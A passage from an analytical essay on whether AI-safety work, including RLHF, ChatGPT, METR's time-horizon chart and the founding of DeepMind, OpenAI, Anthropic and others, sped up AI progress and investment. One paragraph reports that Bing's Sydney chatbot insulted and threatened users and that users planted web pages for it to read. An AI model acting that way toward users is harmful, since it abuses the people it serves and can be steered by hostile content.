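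Another commenter thought the total was much too high. If four big companies had each invested $50 billion, each could have paid for about 55,000 AI workers and their equipment. That seemed too many to hire so quickly, since each company employed only about 100,000–200,000 people in total. This commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives $150 billion, so ChatGPT's $10 billion would be a rise of about 7 per cent. The $10 billion is harder to believe if the total is smaller, but it would also matter more if true.

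### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that investing 2–5 per cent more would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by 1–2 weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He thought that, overall, not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1–4 weeks, while Habryka put the delay at 8–16 weeks.

Most of the gap comes from Habryka's choice to count each dollar ChatGPT attracted as three to five dollars of ordinary AI investment, so that $10 billion counted as $30–50 billion. He thought this money would go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment, much of which pays for applications. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. The rest of the gap comes from the small chance Habryka saw that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and from his belief that the extra money would add to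 total investment.

The square-root formula in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* provides a rough check. If research computing rises in line with investment, a 2–5 per cent increase saves about four to nine days for each year it lasts, which is close to Christiano's figure. Habryka's multiplier makes the increase equivalent to 6–25 per cent, which saves 11–43 days a year. To save even eight weeks, the extra money would have to continue for more than a year, or the race would have to speed up development in some other way.

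Neither the multiplier nor the formula is based on measurements of where the money went. Habryka said he had more or less randomly guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. A multiplier of three to five is plausible for Google's spending on training larger models, but too high for a start-up that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model, even though some of the start-up's money reaches a frontier lab as fees.

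The lasting effect may also be smaller than either man's figure. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, also from 2023, Christiano argued that early investment uses up easy improvements that later investors would otherwise have found. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now would slow later progress by half a day, though he was open to anything from zero to nine-tenths of a day. He also thought a day is more useful to researchers once AI systems are powerful, because they can then study the dangerous behaviour directly. For both reasons, he wasn't sure that extra investment in 2023 was harmful.

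Besides worrying about timelines, Habryka expected that regulation would be harder in a world where Google and Microsoft were both racing. Someone replied that huge companies often welcome rules that hurt their smaller competitors, so the two might end up supporting regulation that slowed everyone down.

In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He reckoned this put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought the strongest case against his record was that people who cared about safety had helped to train large language models at all, and he thought RLHF mattered less.

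### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Habryka returned to the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* with what he thought was new evidence. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, using supervised training on chat transcripts. If so, Microsoft had tried the method that Christiano considered nearly as good as RLHF, and in Habryka's view the result was "economically unviable".

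Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, even though neither used RLHF in the narrow sense. Habryka accepted that poor data might be to blame but offered to bet that more supervised training wouldn't fix the problem. Unlike ChatGPT, Sydney could also search the web, and users were planting pages for it to find.

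Sydney is therefore a poor test of RLHF. Microsoft also kept the chatbot running and limited the length of conversations, so it can't have been completely unviable. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only a little but is much better at preventing terrible ones, and the episode does support this more modest claim. The terrible answers may matter more to a company deciding whether to release a product to millions of people.

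### What investors have spent since

Habryka's range for 2023 was probably about the right size. Stanford HAI's total for corporate investment in 2025, $581.69 billion, was more than double the year before, so its total for 2024 must have been less than $291 billion. The comparison is only rough, because Habryka left out acquisitions and tried to include companies' internal spending. Internal spending is now very large. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms had capital expenditure of $380 billion in 2025.

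The $10 billion looks small next to these sums, but the totals are consistent with both Habryka's and Christiano's views. Habryka could reply that ChatGPT started the whole boom, so he should have credited it with far more investment. Christiano could reply that investors would have put in this much anyway once the models were good enough to be worth it.

They do support Christiano's suggestion that it is better to ask how much earlier the money arrived. When yearly investment doubles every year, starting one week earlier raises a year's total by about 1.3 per cent, which is nearly $8 billion on Stanford's figure for 2025. At that rate, saying that a product added $10 billion to that year's investment is almost the same as saying that it started the boom nine days sooner.

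### METR's chart as evidence for investors

METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein said METR's main concern is AI that can do most of the work of AI research, because progress might then become extremely fast. To see how close AI is to this, METR paid skilled professionals to do a range of tasks, mostly in programming, and recorded how long they took. It then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that it completes in half of its attempts.

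METR's chart of these horizons by release date shows them doubling about every seven months, and more recently every three to four. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors are obsessed with the chart. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores, and that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market.

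The venture capital firm Sequoia used the chart in *2026*, an essay for company founders. The essay calls the performance of AI agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cites METR for the rate of progress. By extending the line, it predicts that by 2028 agents will reliably do tasks that take an expert a full day, by 2034 tasks that take a year, and by 2037 tasks that take a century.

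This shows that investors find the chart useful in making their case, but not that it changed what they bought. Sequoia's partners were also impressed by coding agents they could try for themselves, which had improved sharply in the previous few weeks. In *How to game the METR plot*, an AI researcher suspects that the chart has swayed significant investment decisions, but admits to never having been in the boardrooms where people make them.

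In January, METR (2026) published a note by one of the chart's main authors, who thought many people were reading too much into the chart. METR's best estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author warns that people can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than a model's horizon, since many jobs need success rates of 98 per cent or more. In a follow-up study, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The author also calls it "fraught" to speculate about horizons of months or years, because METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve working with other people. Sequoia's century-long tasks go far beyond what the data can support.

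A more serious criticism is that the chart may help bring about the progress it measures. *measuring is not enough anymore*, a post by someone who had built one of METR's test tasks, compares it to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that his law had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies invested enough to keep up with it. The post argues that the time-horizon chart probably drew more venture funding too, since venture capitalists tend to copy each other, and that it is currently more useful to AI companies and investors than to the public.

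One reader objected that METR's chart can't have affected models released before its publication in March 2025, and that progress depends on computing power, not on anyone's will. The first point is right, so the chart didn't create the trend. The second is weaker, because companies need investors' money to buy computing power.

METR's staff have thought about this problem. One of them, speaking personally, has argued that the chart mostly informed people who could help to reduce the risk, because AI companies already believed they could automate AI research and were aiming to do so, whereas the public was unaware of this. If the chart had mainly attracted investment, the staff member would expect companies to publish plans for reaching particular time horizons and customers to choose models by their scores. METR has also avoided publishing a leaderboard and doesn't colour the models on the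 chart by company.

The absence of such plans is good evidence against a very large effect but not against a small one, which could still be many times METR's budget.

Christiano had accepted a harm of this kind in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which he wrote at the request of the team that became METR. He expected accurate information about AI's abilities to raise investment, but made a "wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times larger than the harm from acceleration. He argued that the people building AI already knew roughly what it could do, while governments and the public did not. In 2023 a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to fund better measurements of AI capabilities, expecting that this would bring superhuman AI closer but still be worthwhile. When the grantmaker surveyed senior safety researchers about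 the plan, roughly 37 per cent of those who replied were torn or found the question complicated.

Careful measurement can also discourage investors. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had been 19 per cent slower. According to The Star, sceptics seized on the result as proof that the AI coding revolution was mostly hype. METR later estimated that the tools probably sped developers up by about 20 per cent. An organisation that publishes whatever it finds will sometimes lower expectations, and its effect on investment depends on whether investors had been underestimating or overestimating AI.

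The chart is also relevant to the argument about ChatGPT. Christiano thought that he and Habryka disagreed so often because he gave more weight to fundamentals and Habryka gave more to chance. Rein told AXRP that he had expected progress to depend on arbitrary decisions by labs, such as who got a deal for chips, and was surprised that the trend was so steady. The steady trend favours Christiano's view, but the chart is too imprecise to show how many weeks ChatGPT sped up progress. With horizons doubling every seven months, a 16-week delay would lower a model's horizon by only about 30 per cent, well within METR's usual margin of error of a factor of two for a single model.

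### What market prices can reveal

Researchers can use prices in financial markets to study what investors believe without asking them. In an event study, researchers compare prices just before and after some news, and repeat this for many similar events so that unrelated news tends to average out.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bond yields moved around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The paper uses government bonds because their payments don't depend on AI profits. In the simplest theory, people who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill them. Borrowers must then offer higher interest to attract their money. If model releases make investors take either possibility more seriously, long-term bond yields should rise.

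Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Investors may have become less hopeful about economic growth or less worried about disaster. Or they may have expected AI's profits to go to rich people who save a lot and buy bonds, or to improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

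The result also depends on which models they included, nearly all of which were closed, meaning that the developer doesn't let other people download them. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked at 47 releases, about half of them open. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases but rose by about the same amount around open ones, leaving almost no effect overall. He also added up the estimates in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper and found they implied that AI releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, a suspiciously large drop from an average of about 4.25 per cent. Both studies assume that labs choose release dates without regard to anything else that moves bond yields, and with so few releases, a handful of coincidences could change the results substantially.

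Share prices provide more direct evidence that a visible product changes what investors believe. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that companies with high exposure to AI earned higher returns than others, and that their share prices responded strongly around the release of frontier models. This fits Christiano and Habryka's assumption that an impressive model can make investors revise their expectations. But a release combines a larger model with better safety training, a new interface and a marketing campaign, so a study of release dates can measure their combined effect but can't show how much of it depended on RLHF.

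*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) comes closest to a test of risk warnings. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles that mentioned both AI and risk to build daily measures of news about privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. She then tested whether companies whose shares moved with each kind of news earned different returns. Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect. The shares most sensitive to it earned about half a percentage point more per month than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other known influences on returns.

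Despite its name, the misinformation measure mostly peaked during news about AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen thinks such news reassured investors by making future rules clearer, and found that the most sensitive companies tended to invest heavily. If she is right, safety policy could encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, even when the rules cost companies money. The study doesn't show that it did, because it measures investors' returns, not how much money companies received. It also has no measure for dangerous failures of AI systems, the category closest to a warning about extinction.

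None of these studies isolates the effect of a single piece of safety work. METR's scores could make this possible, because METR sometimes publishes them after a model is on sale. Researchers could compare share prices in the hours before and after each score is published, using forecasts made beforehand to estimate whether the score was higher or lower than investors expected. If AI shares rose after surprisingly high scores and fell after surprisingly low ones, that would be good evidence that investors were learning from the measurement and not just from the model.

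## How concern about AI risk led to the founding of frontier labs

Some of the people who worried most about AI decided to build it themselves. Concern about risk may have motivated some founders to start labs. Other founders may simply have wanted to build AI, but received introductions, money or labour from people who were worried about it.

When founders explain their motives years later, they have reputations to protect and sometimes lawsuits to win. Emails and announcements from the time are better evidence, although people also write those to persuade.

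### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had shown the clearest earlier interest in AI risk. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, was mostly about how to define and measure intelligence, but he ended it by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and that people should prepare for this. His research won a $10,000 prize from a Canadian affiliate of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had co-founded to make such machines safe. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

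Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer, had wanted to build AI since he was young. He and Legg met at University College London, and in August 2010 both spoke at the Singularity Institute's annual conference in San Francisco. The investor Peter Thiel was one of the institute's main donors. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis got Thiel's attention by talking about chess, and Thiel's firm later invested £1.4 million.

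Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was another early investor. He had started worrying about AI in 2009 after reading Yudkowsky's essays, and he hoped owning part of an AI company would let him argue for safety from the inside. By April 2023 he thought this strategy had failed, according to the news site Semafor.

DeepMind therefore reached Thiel, and raised some of its first money, through people concerned about AI risk. Hassabis has said he went to the conference hoping to meet Thiel, so he might have managed it without Yudkowsky. But few other investors in 2010 would have backed a company whose stated aim was general AI, and the Singularity Institute had already brought together several who would.

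It is less clear that concern about AI risk motivated the founders to start DeepMind. Legg believed AI was dangerous, but he had also spent years trying to understand intelligence for its own sake. The founders did take the danger seriously enough to make an ethics board one of their conditions when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

### OpenAI

In *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, Bostrom argued that a machine much smarter than people might pursue its goals at humanity's expense, and that its makers might get only one chance to give it the right goals. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter a month later and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended it in a February 2015 blog post on the threat from superhuman AI.

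In his next post on the subject, Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic; Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy; and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute. So Altman was already discussing AI with people worried about its risks before he proposed a lab.

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", a line quoted by The Tech Emails Files, an online index of exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

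A month later Altman sent Musk a plan, and Musk agreed to all of it. The lab would aim to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people, and a board of five would decide how to use the technology. For the board, Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money funded Open Philanthropy. He also wanted to delay a letter about AI regulation until the lab was under way.

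These emails express a real fear, but mostly about which people would control AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that if it won, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news. Bostrom was more concerned that nobody would be able to control a superhuman system. A trusted rival lab could help with Musk's problem but would do much less for Bostrom's, because a badly designed superhuman system is dangerous whoever owns it. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman understood this, writing to Musk in January 2018, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

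Musk has since given a more personal account. Testifying in April 2026, he traced OpenAI to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines (Fortune, 2026). The quarrel may well have happened, and it fits his fear of Google, but the surviving proposal came from Altman and doesn't mention Page. Musk also had a reason to stress his idealism, because his lawsuit accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. But emails that OpenAI released in its defence showed that he had backed plans for a for-profit company and insisted on raising "billions" to be relevant compared with Google (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024). The case ended in May 2026 after a jury rejected his lawsuit (Tabios, 2026).

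OpenAI chose its emails to embarrass Musk, so the selection is slanted. The emails are still better evidence of what the founders were thinking in 2015 than his testimony is, because nobody wrote them to persuade a jury.

### Who paid for OpenAI and who joined it

Musk also shaped OpenAI's first public claim about its funding. In November 2015 he told Brockman that $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. The nonprofit received about $130 million in donations over the following years, less than $45 million of it from Musk.

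Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years from 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In its published explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy said the main benefit would come from its partnership with OpenAI, not simply from paying for more research. It also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

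The grant came from a funder that wanted to reduce risk from AI, and it made up more than a fifth of all the donations OpenAI received. It can't have caused OpenAI's founding, because it came more than a year later, and Musk and other rich donors might have given the money instead. But by early 2018 Musk was threatening to withdraw and OpenAI was looking for much larger sums, so $10 million a year from a reliable donor may have been unusually useful.

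Some of OpenAI's staff, including Amodei and Christiano, joined because of AI risk. The evidence about the founding researchers is more mixed. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make them all "massive counteroffers". He said they were all motivated by the mission, but he still wanted to raise their pay by $100,000–200,000 a year. Brockman's figures from two months later suggest that money wasn't the main attraction. Founding staff were getting $275,000 a year plus a small stake in Y Combinator's companies, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million.

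Openness was part of the mission that attracted people to OpenAI. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that publishing AI research freely could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

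### Anthropic

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led safety research before helping lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) reports that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to have meaningful conversations with it about human values. He then argued for making GPT-3 as large as possible, using all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, but not releasing it immediately. This was meant to give OpenAI a longer lead over less careful developers.

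Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020. OpenAI's announcement said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported in June 2021 that at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined him and Daniela Amodei.

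On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, Amodei denied the common claim that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because it had become too commercial after Microsoft's investment. He pointed out that his own team had built GPT-3, the model OpenAI was selling. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. Sutskever gave a less flattering account in a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, recalling that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions.

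The accounts are compatible. Someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic and distrusts the people in charge of it has a principled reason to want their jobs, which makes it almost impossible for an outsider to tell principle from ambition. Neither Sutskever nor Amodei is a neutral witness, since Sutskever was on the other side of the dispute and Amodei was running a rival company when he spoke to Fridman.

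Anthropic (2021) described itself in its first funding announcement as "an AI safety and research company". Amodei said there that its goal was to make research advances that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them for people's benefit. Anthropic was open about its plan to advance capabilities, although some supporters who wanted it to work only on safety may have heard a promise to do so.

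Its early money came largely from people who shared the founders' worries:

| Round | Amount | Led by | Others named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, announced May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt |
| Series B, announced April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Caroline Ellison, James McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |

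Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as a priority. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Bankman-Fried and Amodei shared concerns about powerful AI and met through mutual acquaintances soon after Amodei left OpenAI. Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in Anthropic for a 13.5 per cent stake, valuing the company at about $3.7 billion.

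That was about 71 per cent of the $704 million Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. According to its Series B announcement, Anthropic had around 40 people, so it raised more than $14 million per employee in that round, before it had released a product to the public. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt invested in the first round, which suggests that the team could have raised some money from ordinary technology investors, but raising this much from them would have been much harder before ChatGPT.

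Bankman-Fried was illegally using FTX customers' money for many other bets at the time. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024. By then Anthropic no longer depended on donors worried about AI risk. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total it had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion. The first two rounds supplied only 0.5 per cent of that, but they paid for the team and early models that attracted the later investors who supplied the rest.

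### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he wrote that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant and that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis [Hassabis]". He was later disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion and texted Altman that it was "a bait and switch", according to the exhibits indexed by The Tech Emails Files.

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a pause. He argued that an AI built to seek the truth and understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. This is a weak safety argument, and xAI did not need safety-minded donors to act on it. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December.

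In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other OpenAI board members to remove Altman as chief executive, after writing a long memo that accused him of a consistent pattern of lying. Altman returned within days. In June 2024, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. The company's launch statement doesn't mention the dispute. It says the company will build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and will be free of short-term commercial pressure. It also says the company plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

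Sutskever's company raised $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion more the following spring, at a valuation of $32 billion. It still had no product in November 2025. One of its first investors was Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen has attacked warnings about AI risk. An investor could think Sutskever might build something valuable without sharing his fears about AI.

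Concern about AI risk doesn't have to lead to a frontier lab. Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 as a nonprofit to develop AI that explains and predicts things without acting in the world. Its funding of about $30 million, from Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and others, was about one per cent of Safe Superintelligence's.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

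People often cite the remark as evidence that warnings about AI backfire, and they often leave out its qualifications. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) describes Yudkowsky as someone "who Sam Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize". Altman had said only that this was possible, and he may also have been teasing, since he knew that Yudkowsky would hate the compliment.

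Altman's claim about DeepMind is the best supported, because of the introduction to Thiel. His claim about general interest in AGI is plausible, and Tallinn is a clear example. The evidence for his claim about OpenAI is weaker. His proposals to Musk in May and June 2015 don't mention Yudkowsky, and the book he recommended that year was Bostrom's. Yudkowsky could still have influenced the decision indirectly, since he had influenced Bostrom and Altman knew the head of his institute. Altman is also well placed to describe his own decision, but he did so more than seven years later, after ChatGPT had made the founding of OpenAI look far more important.

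Even if all three claims are true, it doesn't follow that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else, including the researchers who invented the transformer and everyone who designed the chips.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by turning an emerging spirit of cooperation into a contest over who would own AI. The emails partly support this. Altman's first message already discussed building AI before Google did, and by December 2015 DeepMind was trying to hire back OpenAI's staff. But Musk already distrusted DeepMind and Google, so there may have been little cooperation to lose.

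### Distrust of the existing lab

Most of these labs were founded by people who had come into conflict with an existing lab or distrusted it. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's leadership, and Elon Musk came to distrust both Google and OpenAI before he founded xAI. Ilya Sutskever had tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive before he left to co-found Safe Superintelligence. DeepMind is an exception, because no comparable lab existed when it started.

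The founders' reasoning usually begins with replaceability, the idea that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. If so, staying out won't prevent the danger, and it is better for a careful group to be in front. Altman's first email to Musk makes nearly all of this argument. It can be valid, because labs may differ in how careful they are. Its weakness is that it sets no limit on the number of labs, since anyone who trusts themselves more than the existing labs can make it, including people who have lost faith in a founder who made it before them.

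Concern about risk contributed different things in each case:

| Lab | Motive | Introductions | Early money | Early staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Partly, at least for Legg | Yes, to Thiel | Partly, including Tallinn | Little evidence |
| OpenAI | Yes, but largely fear of Google's control | Some | Yes, from Musk and later Open Philanthropy | Some |
| Anthropic | Yes, mixed with a leadership dispute | Yes, to Bankman-Fried | Mostly | Yes |
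| xAI | Partly | Little evidence | Mainly ordinary investors | Little evidence |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes, by its own account | Little evidence | Ordinary investors | Some |

Donors worried about AI risk became less important as commercial investors learned what AI was worth. An AI founder in 2010 needed a funder with unusual beliefs, whereas a famous researcher in 2024 could raise a billion dollars from the same firms that fund software companies. This limits what safety-minded funders could achieve today by refusing to invest, but it doesn't show whether their earlier funding was justified.

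A list of labs overstates how often distrust leads to a new one, because it leaves out people who lost trust in a lab and did something else. Christiano left OpenAI at almost the same time as Amodei and started a small research nonprofit, part of which later became METR. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and left the industry, accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a letter saying the world was in peril. Such departures are much more common than new frontier labs, which require a founder who can attract hundreds of millions of dollars.

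Frontier labs also don't need founders who are worried about AI risk. Meta started its AI laboratory in 2013, and the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek both began in 2023. Distrust of other labs' safety was not a leading reason for founding any of the three. Without any concern about AI risk, several companies would still be competing to build AI by now. Of the labs in the table, Anthropic's founding is the hardest to imagine without that concern, which was the source of its stated purpose and so much of its money and staff.

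### Ambition, money and quarrels

Concern about risk makes a good founding story, so founders have an incentive to leave out their other reasons. Scientific ambition is the easiest of these to overlook because it sounds like the safety case. People who want to study the most advanced AI need access to it, whether their motive is safety or fascination. Sutskever's July 2017 memo to Musk, "The business of building AGI", is a good example. It is mainly a list of goals for chips, staff numbers and getting the best results every year, and the word "safe" appears in the introduction to the list.

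Judging by the 2016 pay figures, money was probably not the main reason people joined OpenAI at the start. Money became more important once the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions". In his private journal, which became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

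Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held about $20 billion in shares after the company went public in November 2026. They have all pledged to give away 80 per cent, but the pledge isn't legally binding, and each would still have about $4 billion after fulfilling it. This doesn't prove that they founded Anthropic to get rich. They left good jobs to start it, and in early 2021 they couldn't have expected it to become a trillion-dollar company.

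Money may have a stronger effect on what the labs do now. On the website for its share sale, Anthropic says it is dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks, but it quotes its founders on scientific discovery, economic growth and cures for disease. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

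Personal conflict was part of almost every founding after DeepMind's. During the 2017 negotiations, Musk wanted to be chief executive of the proposed company and hold more than half its shares. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." OpenAI existed to prevent such a dictatorship, and they feared that the new structure would let Musk become a dictator instead. In the same email, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough.

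The founders of frontier labs believed they were arguing about who would control the most powerful technology in history. This made it harder for them to compromise or work for a rival, whereas most of the quarrels over titles and shares that are common in start-ups end with someone taking a job elsewhere. The same belief had also brought the founders rich supporters and talented colleagues who were willing to leave with them.

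## Whether the safety-motivated labs made AI arrive sooner

How much the safety-motivated labs sped up AI depends on how soon others would have done the same work. The work most likely to have sped it up was OpenAI's between 2018 and 2020, when several people who later founded Anthropic helped turn a little-noticed language model into GPT-3.

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that these people sped up AI a great deal. He relies heavily on Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. Ellen thinks powerful AI can't be made safe, and he warns readers that his account isn't balanced. However, Anthropic's founders confirm much of the history.

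### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI's Alec Radford built GPT-1 in 2018. Dario Amodei's safety researchers had been testing RLHF on simple problems, such as teaching a simulated figure to do backflips, and wanted to try it on language, but GPT-1 was too limited. In a conversation Anthropic recorded between its co-founders, one says the "whole reason for scaling these models up" was that they weren't smart enough for RLHF. Another says the scaling research was done within OpenAI's safety team, which hoped that forecasting AI progress would make people take safety seriously.

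GPT-1 had about 117 million parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many as GPT-1 two years earlier. OpenAI estimated that training GPT-1 took just under one petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion operations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, according to its paper, or about 3,800 times as much computing.

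Scaling laws gave OpenAI a reason to expect that this would work. They are formulas for how a model improves as its developer adds parameters, data or computing power. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and several colleagues published a paper that found roughly

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, and C is the computing power that goes into training. Ten times more computing cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. This is a modest gain, but some of the trends in the paper held over a more than ten-million-fold range, so researchers could use small, cheap models to predict how good an expensive one would be. Nick Joseph, who works at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that this predictability gave the researchers the confidence to train GPT-3. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company writes that members of its future founding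 team developed the scaling laws and then led the effort to train the model.

According to Hao, many people at OpenAI doubted that Amodei's plan to use ten thousand chips at once would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Other researchers thought a few dozen chips were a lot. But powerful colleagues backed Amodei for their own reasons. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project possible. OpenAI might therefore have built something like GPT-3 without its safety-minded staff, though perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

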